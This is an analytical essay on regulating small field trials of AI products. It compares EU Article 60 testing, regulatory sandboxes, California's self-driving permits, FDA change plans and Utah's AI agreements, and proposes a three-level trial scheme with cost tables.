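Amendments to the EU AI Act opened Article 60, which covers real-world testing, to AI in products such as medical devices and let member states create a similar route for cars and aircraft, according to the law firm Cooley. The wider testing rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*.

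For 16 months, a company needs approval to run an Article 60 trial of hiring software, but the main duties for launching that software are not yet in force. A trial that does not meet the article's conditions loses its special status and may legally count as putting the system into use. Until December 2027, this has few consequences under the high-risk rules, though privacy and discrimination law still apply. A company could therefore skip the application and call its trial a small launch. Companies have another reason to launch early, because the act largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design.

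Neither the Commission nor any national authority appears to have published a count of Article 60 trials. Companies must register most of them in an EU database, which could eventually provide the list of trials needed to test the fixed-cost claim properly. But only the authorities can see an entry unless the company agrees to make it public.

### Eleven systems in a sandbox

Better figures exist for sandboxes, and they show that few are operating. Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, cites an August 2025 count in which one of the 27 EU member states had a working AI sandbox, five were setting one up and 16 had announced no plans. By May 2026 there was still only one, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had already described Denmark's as operational, so the count depends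 partly on what qualifies as a working sandbox. In Germany, a pilot project reported by ZEVEDI (2026) worked through two use cases to find out what companies would want from a sandbox.

Every count of AI sandboxes includes Spain's, which received 44 applications, admitted 12 high-risk systems in April 2025 and finished with 11 in June 2026. *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, 2026) lists its three phases as training and advice on the law, analysis and adaptation of the systems, and a compliance check. The published phases do not include a trial with users, although AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI regulator, describes a sandbox as a place to test a system in real conditions before launch. The main product was a set of guides for other companies.

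Spain's programme was thus mostly compliance advice, though it was called testing. Such advice can still be useful. If a guide saves each later company a month of legal work, it lowers a fixed cost for all of them, much as published FDA guidance shortened device reviews. Sandboxes also help small firms because they can join for free and, like other participants, avoid fines under the act if they follow the authority's guidance in good faith. Participants remain liable if they harm someone.

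Supporters of sandboxes often point to Britain's financial regulator, which started one in 2016. The Future of Life Institute reports that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent, and that firms that completed their tests raised 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But the regulator chose the participants, and presumably preferred promising firms that would have attracted investors anyway.

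### California's permits for self-driving cars

California's rules for self-driving cars are the clearest case of an AI product needing separate permits for trials and launch. A company needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test cars with a safety driver, another to test them without one, and a third to deploy them to the public. Self-driving taxi services also need permits from a second agency.

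| Permit | Available since | Companies holding it in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | 2014 | About 30 |
| Testing without a driver | 2018 | About 6 |
| Deployment | 2018 | 3 |

Requiring a permit did not prevent trials of self-driving cars. Dozens of companies obtained one, and the first permit cost only $150. It is less clear that the permit system led to the trials, since Waymo, Google's sister company, let several hundred people in the Phoenix area try its cars from 2017, in a state that required no comparable permit. A self-driving car that drives badly is obviously dangerous and expensive to its maker, so *L* is large enough to make a trial worthwhile without a rule.

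Even a cheap permit requirement can lead a company to relocate a trial, as it did with Uber. In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars with safety drivers. It refused to apply for the $150 permit, arguing that the cars needed constant supervision and so were not autonomous. The DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber sent them to Arizona. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe while the safety driver was looking at a phone.

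Uber did not want to accept that its cars came under the rules, and a permit also meant reporting crashes and the occasions when a driver had to take over. The fee was clearly not its concern. California's rules probably would not have prevented the death, because they did not require an examination of the car's software or its safety drivers' habits.

Trucks are a simpler case of a rule that blocked trials. California long banned self-driving vehicles above 10,001 pounds from its roads and fell behind Texas and Arizona, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. California lifted its ban in April 2026, as the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced.

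The same rules set a minimum size for trials. Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*, reports that a company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy light vehicles. Each figure is 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also submit a structured argument that its vehicles are safe.

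Each phase requires 50,000 miles of driving, even for a company that wants to deploy only five cars. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would complete a phase in 50 days, but two cars would need 250. For measuring safety, 50,000 miles is a small sample. If a company drives that far without a serious crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one serious crash per 17,000 miles. Americans drive about 80 million miles for every road death. The required driving can reveal that a car often makes mistakes, but a company would need to observe a much larger deployment to show that its cars save lives.

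Cruise, owned by General Motors, completed the permit steps and still failed after launch. In August 2023, the state let it charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. Two months later, one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because it believed the company had withheld information. The state could stop the service within weeks because it had kept the power to withdraw permits.

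Yearly test mileage is a misleading measure of self-driving activity. Companies reported about 9 million test miles in California in 2023 and about half as many in 2024. Cruise had stopped testing there, but Waymo's paid driverless trips, which did not count as tests, were growing quickly.

Tesla ran the largest experiment outside the permit system. It told the DMV that its "Full Self-Driving" software was a driver-assistance feature because the customer had to keep watching the road, so customers needed no testing permit to use it. Tesla began with a field trial in October 2020, releasing a "beta" to a small group of owners. Two years later it launched the software to any North American buyer but still called it a beta. A federal recall of the beta in February 2023 covered about 363,000 cars.

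### The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles

US safety standards are written for cars driven by people, with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors. The federal road safety agency can exempt vehicles without these features, usually for two years. The exemption covers up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period, so on paper it is a permit for a limited trial.

Hardly anyone has used this exemption for self-driving vehicles. Nuro applied in October 2018 for a small delivery vehicle with no room for a person and received the first such exemption 16 months later, in February 2020. It allowed Nuro to put up to 5,000 vehicles on the road over two years. Nuro built only a small number and later turned to supplying its technology for other companies' vehicles.

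General Motors applied for exemptions in 2018 for a car without a steering wheel and in 2022 for a shuttle called the Origin, and abandoned both. It cited regulatory uncertainty and high costs when it gave up the Origin in 2024. A limit of 2,500 vehicles is generous for a trial, but a car factory has to spread the cost of its equipment over many more. A trial is worth less without a good prospect of a full launch, as with engineered crops in Europe. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit to 100,000, but it never became law.

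Waymo avoided the problem by putting its sensors and software into ordinary cars that still had steering wheels, so the exemption rule influenced vehicle design more than the number of trials. Established carmakers also have an easier route than start-ups. Under a 2015 law, a company that was already making certified cars can test non-standard ones on public roads without an exemption if it does not sell them.

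### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Makers of AI medical devices face the bundling problem because a significant change to a device can require a new submission to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they might bring. It can then make any change that fits the plan without a new submission.

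A plan can greatly reduce bundling. Suppose a company improves its X-ray software eight times a year, loses $200,000 for each improvement it holds back for a year, and spends $200,000 on every submission. By the earlier formula, it should combine four changes at a time and apply twice a year. If a plan reduces the cost to $12,500 of testing and records per change, the best bundle is a single change, so doctors get each improvement when it is ready.

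However, a plan does not usually lead to a small trial. A company can often test a change in the laboratory, using tests that a regulator has agreed to, by running the new version on stored scans with known diagnoses. The update may then launch in every hospital without a limited release first. Stored scans are a good test of whether software can spot a tumour, but they can't show whether radiologists will trust it too much.

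The original approval rarely fills that gap. Windecker and colleagues (2025) examined 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised and found reports of clinical performance studies for just over half. Only 12 of those studies were randomised. The FDA authorised most of the devices as equivalent to an existing product, a route on which it often accepts tests on past data. The permits therefore didn't block trials, but they didn't produce many either. They mostly led companies to run laboratory evaluations, whereas the early feasibility studies depend on patients.

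### Utah's agreements with AI companies

A 2024 Utah law, S.B. 149, created an AI office and a "Learning Lab". Companies can apply for relief from particular state rules while they test a product under the lab's supervision, as IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* explains. An agreement can't waive federal law. It lasts up to 12 months, can be extended once, and can limit who uses the product.

Utah reached its first agreement, with the start-up ElizaChat, by the end of 2024. ElizaChat was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers and worried that the state might accuse it of practising therapy without a licence. The agreement gave it time to correct a violation before facing a penalty. The law had taken effect that May, so the process took at most eight months. Utah does not seem to publish how long applicants typically wait.

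A bolder agreement followed in January 2026, allowing the start-up Doctronic to use an AI system to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, excluding addictive painkillers and some other risky types. The release is staged, with doctors checking the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class on its own. If they find no harmful renewals among the 250, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.2 percent on the rate of harmful renewals, so one in every 200 would still be possible.

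Here the permit did make a trial possible, because state law normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The trial resembles a launch in that Doctronic charges a fee and offers the service to eligible patients throughout the state rather than to a fixed group. The agreement limits the trial by place, time and type of drug.

There is little evidence about results. Before the agreement, Doctronic reported that, by its own figures, its system and human doctors had chosen the same treatment in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases. But diagnosing a new illness is a different task from renewing an old prescription. A useful report from Utah would count the renewals that doctors overruled and the patients who later needed medical help, and compare them with renewals by an ordinary clinic. Without that comparison, the state could learn that patients liked the service without learning whether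 it was safer or more dangerous than the one it replaced.

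## Designing a lighter route for small trials

Utah negotiated the limits of Doctronic's trial with Doctronic alone. A general rule has to set limits for products the regulator has never seen. In the two-step model, the rule should lower *T*, the charge on the trial, without letting companies pass off launches as trials.

### Five designs

A notification scheme, such as Australia's for clinical trials, removes most of the wait but not the paperwork, and the regulator still knows that the trial exists. Such a scheme fails if nobody reads the notices, or if another body, such as an ethics committee, takes over the regulator's work and becomes just as slow.

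An exemption also removes the paperwork, so *T* falls to zero for a sponsor that stays below a cap on people, days or money at risk. But, as with the ten-acre limit for pesticide tests, the regulator cannot count these trials, and some sponsors will keep theirs too small to be useful. The regulator may also not notice when a trial goes wrong.

A regulator can also clear a site once for many trials, as with the shared test sites for wave devices. The AI equivalent might be a hosting service with identity checks, activity logs and a reliable off switch. Each sponsor would then only have to show that its trial fits the service's terms. If just two trials shared a 30-day clearance, each trial's share would be 15 days, well below the roughly 24 days at which the sponsor in the example gives up its trial. But a flaw in the service affects every trial on it, and clearing the service reveals little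 about the products.

The FDA's change plans suggest a fourth design. In one review, a sponsor and reviewer could agree on the trial, the results that would justify a launch, and the launch itself. The sponsor would then bear the fixed approval cost only once, whether or not it ran a trial. This works only if both sides can describe a good result clearly in advance, because a vague description would let the sponsor launch regardless of the trial's results.

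Finally, the regulator can review the company at regular intervals and not charge for each product at all.

The table applies these designs to the invented product, which loses $100,000 per day of delay. A launch needs a 30-day review unless the design replaces it. A notice takes three days, and five trials share the cleared platform.

| Design | Charge before the first trial user | Trial first | Direct launch | Cheaper route |
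|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approvals for trial and launch | One 30-day review | $7.6m | $7.0m | Direct launch, by $0.6m |
| Notice | One 3-day filing | $4.9m | $7.0m | Trial, by $2.1m |
| Exemption below a cap | None | $4.6m | $7.0m | Trial, by $2.4m |
| Platform cleared once | 6 days' share of a review | $5.2m | $7.0m | Trial, by $1.8m |
| Trial and launch agreed in one plan | One 30-day review | $4.8m | $7.0m | Trial, by $2.2m |
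| Company review | None for each product | $1.8m | $4.0m | Trial, by $2.2m |

All five make the trial the cheaper route, and by similar amounts, so a regulator should choose between them mainly by how they fail. Only company review also removes the launch charge, so the sponsor would go ahead with any product it expects to earn more than $1.8 million, compared with $4.6 million under the exemption. The company would still have to pay to be reviewed, a cost the table leaves out.

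### Reviewing the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that American rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers instead of particular models. For example, they suggest the rules could cover developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

One of their main reasons is that it is hard to define a new model. Carpenter and Ezell saw much the same difficulty in drug-style approval. Requiring a review after every small change would be unworkable, but a looser rule could miss an important change. Thresholds based on the computing power used in training have a similar problem. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding because it spent longer reasoning about each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would almost certainly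 have fallen below the threshold in a California bill that year. A trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse in one way, because it would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in its models, and on how it tested for them. It would also report major decisions made between those reports, whether or not it called the result a new model. Ten small trials would then need no more reviews than one. But their framework leaves open whether the duties should be as light as disclosure or as heavy as the inspection of nuclear plants. If they included government approval of each release, each trial would again carry its own approval cost.

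A company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the trigger. Courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and few enough firms spend this much that an attempt would be obvious. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that dangerous abilities could spread to developers well behind the leaders, and they admit they have no very good answer to this.

Ball criticised the government's informal licensing of GPT-5.6 and returned to the subject in *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026). According to SmarterX, he proposed that government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework. The standard would then be public, but a company could write one that is easy to meet.

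He also argued, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that a leading model earns high profits for only a few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts six months, a 30-day review uses up a sixth of it, so each day of delay may be unusually expensive for the makers of these models.

### Four gates before the first user

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes the opposite approach, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. A company that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to pass four gates before anyone could use it:

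1. It reports how much computing power it plans to use.
2. It gets permission to train, after describing the model, predicting its abilities and showing that its data centres are secure.
3. It agrees with the regulator on a list of safety requirements and a plan of experiments to test them.
4. It gets a deployment card that sets out the permitted uses. Any other deployment is illegal.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires one approval before a trial's first user takes part, while an exemption for trials below a cap would require none.

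A company would not have to go through a full wait at each of the four gates. The company and the regulator would work out the requirements during training, which takes months anyway, and the company could submit evidence as it became available. The regulator could clear data centres in advance and publish accepted ways of meeting common requirements. After launch, a company would notify the regulator when it retrained a model to fix a safety problem, but could generally keep the model in use.

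When the company chooses between a trial and a direct launch, it has already paid for the first three gates, so only the fourth affects the choice. The proposed process has no separate route for a small trial. A company could presumably ask for a card limited to 500 users, but it would then need another approval for the launch. This is the case in the first row of the table, where a direct launch is cheaper. The regulator could avoid the second approval by issuing one card that lists each step and the results needed to reach the next.

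The case for such early gates is that a model can do harm before it has outside users. A foreign government might steal it, or the company might use it carelessly in its own work. A lighter route for field trials would not reduce either risk.

### Early approval and later withdrawal

A lighter check at the start is easier to defend if the regulator can withdraw the product later. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model the best balance between initial checks and later withdrawal. Let *q* be the probability, given the evidence so far, that a product does more good than harm. Before launch, the best policy is to abandon the product if *q* falls to a lower threshold, launch it if *q* rises to an upper threshold, and keep testing in between. Learning continues after launch, and the product should come off the market if *q* falls to a third threshold between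 the other two.

Suppose the lines are at 20, 50 and 80 percent. A product with a 40 percent chance of being good is too doubtful to stay on the market but still worth testing, because a test costs little compared with the harm a bad product does after launch. On this reasoning, a regulator should permit trials of many products that it would not let anyone sell.

Companies would not choose these lines themselves, because they bear only part of the harm and receive only part of the benefit. If a product does little good for anyone but its maker, the regulator should hold to the ideal lines for launch and withdrawal and use liability to discourage excessive testing. If it does outsiders a lot of good, as a vaccine does in a pandemic, the company has too little reason to test it, so the regulator should approve sooner, withdraw less readily and lift liability. For a given approval standard,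 liability reduces testing more than a threat of forced withdrawal at the same point, because it takes more of the company's profit.

These findings assume that test results are public and that the company pays for the tests. The main version of the model also assumes that withdrawal costs nothing, which is a fair approximation for a hosted chatbot but not for downloadable weights. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study cases where evidence comes only after an activity begins and undoing it is expensive. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reconsider its decision.

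Henry and colleagues also assume that tests before launch cost money but harm nobody. Of their assumptions, this is the most likely to be false for a powerful AI system.

Irreversible harm is the subject of Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, a new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some industries that have adopted it by then cannot go back. An industry should adopt the technology only once the yearly gain is greater than

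*μλη* × (the loss from being unable to go back)

where *μ* is the probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and *η* is the chance that the industry is stuck. In their example, these are 20 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent, so the yearly gain has to exceed 0.5 percent of the loss. Every year without a disaster lowers *μ*, which falls to about 8 percent after 20 years, and more industries can then adopt the technology. Full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology can also do more damage.

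This is a good argument for gradual release, but it does not support small trials. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same speed no matter how few industries use the technology, so in their model a trial would teach no more than waiting. They leave experiments for future work. Their proposed "sandbox" would let industries where the possible damage is small use the technology freely while the others wait. It limits the severity of harm but does not cap the number of users.

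Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, propose a cap on quantity that the regulator raises or lowers as it learns more. The developer can expand freely up to the cap. They designed this rule for a regulator that does not know what the developer has learned. If disasters are rare but enormous, each month without one makes the developer slightly more confident, perhaps just enough to continue when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. A fixed limit on users at each step prevents that small gain in confidence from leading to a launch.

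### When one user is enough

A cap on the number of users makes sense if harm grows in proportion to that number, as Guerreiro and colleagues assume. That assumption is reasonable for the invented assistant. If a bad launch to 50 million people does $60 million of harm to outsiders, a bad trial with 500 people does about $600, while delaying the trial by 30 days costs $3 million.

Now suppose a single user could do $10 billion of damage with the system, for instance by attacking hospital computers, and a 30-day review would prevent half of such attacks. The review is worth its cost if the chance of an attack during the trial is above about 1 in 1,700. The number of participants matters only through its effect on that chance.

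If one person in a million would attempt the attack, a trial with 500 randomly chosen people has a 0.05 percent chance of including an attacker, while a launch to 50 million people would almost certainly include one. But trial participants are rarely a random sample, and an attacker has a strong reason to apply early. One account could also run thousands of copies of an AI agent.

Limits on what each user can do are often more reliable. If 500 people each give a shopping agent a prepaid card with $200 on it, the agent can spend at most $100,000. The bank enforces that limit, so it holds even if the agent fails to follow instructions. For other systems, the sponsor could check identities, restrict computing power per account and keep the model on its own servers.

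Full review before any trial is better when a single user could cause an irreversible disaster and the review has a decent chance of finding the danger. The same review should then come before any first release, large or small, and also cover the later launch. Otherwise the sponsor could avoid a review by skipping the trial.

### Three ways to abuse an exemption

With a cap of 500 people per trial, a company could reach 50 million users through 100,000 exempt trials. The cap should therefore apply to the total number of outside participants in all exempt trials by a company and its affiliates. American pesticide law limits total acreage in a similar way. Counting participants separately for each model would lead to arguments about whether two versions were the same model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples suggest these arguments would be hard to settle.

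The total should include everyone who has had access in the past year. Otherwise, a sponsor could reach 26,000 people a year by replacing its 500 participants every week. The total should exclude people who might use the product later, because counting them would make pilots as expensive as they can be under the environmental rule against splitting projects. It should also exclude ordinary A/B tests on an approved product, since a plan for changes can cover them.

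A company can also call a mass release a preview, as thalidomide's American distributor called its drug "investigational" and Tesla called its driving software a beta. The rule should treat a release as a launch, whatever its name, if it exceeds the cap or if anyone can join without being selected. It could also forbid general advertising during a trial, as the FDA forbids sponsors from promoting a device they are still investigating.

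The third abuse is a trial with no stated outcome or end date, which can go on for years without answering a question. Before the trial starts, the sponsor should write down what it wants to learn, how it will measure the outcome and what result would make it stop the trial. Access should end on a fixed date unless the sponsor has reported its results and obtained an extension. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025) also recommends limiting the scope and duration of waivers for AI companies, to reduce the risk that a waiver becomes a privilege.

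Compulsory reports would supply evidence that existing schemes lack. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, published a decade after Britain's financial sandbox began, Allen (2025) found evidence that sandboxes help the technology firms inside them, but no evidence on whether the resulting products benefit anyone else.

A sponsor can still choose the wrong outcome to measure, as OpenAI did when it relied on user ratings in April 2025, but a written plan at least lets a reviewer object.

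### A scheme with three levels

The following scheme combines several of these designs. Its numbers are illustrative.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with access, in total | Up to 500 | Up to 20,000 | No limit |
| Worst harm one user could cause | Small, with a limit that the AI system cannot override | Serious, but confined to a few people | Any |
| Review before starting | One-day notice | 7 days, after a Level 1 report; silence counts as consent | 30 days, or 14 after a completed Level 2 trial |
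| Longest duration | 90 days | 180 days | None |
| Stopping condition | Pause if the system may have seriously harmed a participant | End if serious harm exceeds that in a comparison group by an agreed margin | The regulator can order withdrawal |

A system goes to the higher of the levels that the first two rows require. A model that could help one person carry out a mass-casualty attack is at Level 3 even if only 20 people will use it. The model's 30-day review covers the small trial and, if the results meet agreed conditions, the launch.

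The invented assistant qualifies for Level 1. As before, its first trial costs $200,000 and catches 60 percent of bad products. Suppose a Level 2 trial costs $300,000 and catches half of the bad products that remain.

| Route | Sponsor's expected cost | Products that reach the public in a bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Direct launch | $7.0m | 10% |
| Level 1, then launch | $4.7m | 4% |
| Levels 1 and 2, then launch | $3.3m | 2% |

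The last route costs $0.3 million for the notice and the first trial, $0.9 million for Level 2, $1.3 million for the launch review and $0.8 million for bad launches. It is the cheapest route only because its launch review is shorter. If that review still took 30 days, the route would cost $4.8 million, and the sponsor would stop after Level 1.

A shorter launch review may miss faults that a full one would find. But even if the full review caught half of all bad products and the short one caught none, 2 percent of products would reach the public in a bad state after both trials, compared with 5 percent after a direct launch.

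The scheme is more likely to fail if trials delay the launch. If the sponsor has to wait two weeks for the results of each trial, the full route costs $6.0 million, still less than the $7.0 million for a direct launch. But if the full review also catches half of the bad products, a direct launch costs only $5.0 million, so the sponsor will skip both trials. The regulator would then have to make at least the first trial compulsory.

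Sponsors would choose their own level and often prefer a low one. A periodic company review could check whether they had classified their systems honestly and counted every participant. A sponsor that failed either check could lose access to Level 1 for a few years, a serious penalty for a company that depends on quick trials.

The stopping conditions also need to be chosen carefully. If Level 2 required a sponsor to stop at the first user who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, almost no chatbot trial would last a week. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 14 of 20,000 typical users would show such signs each week.
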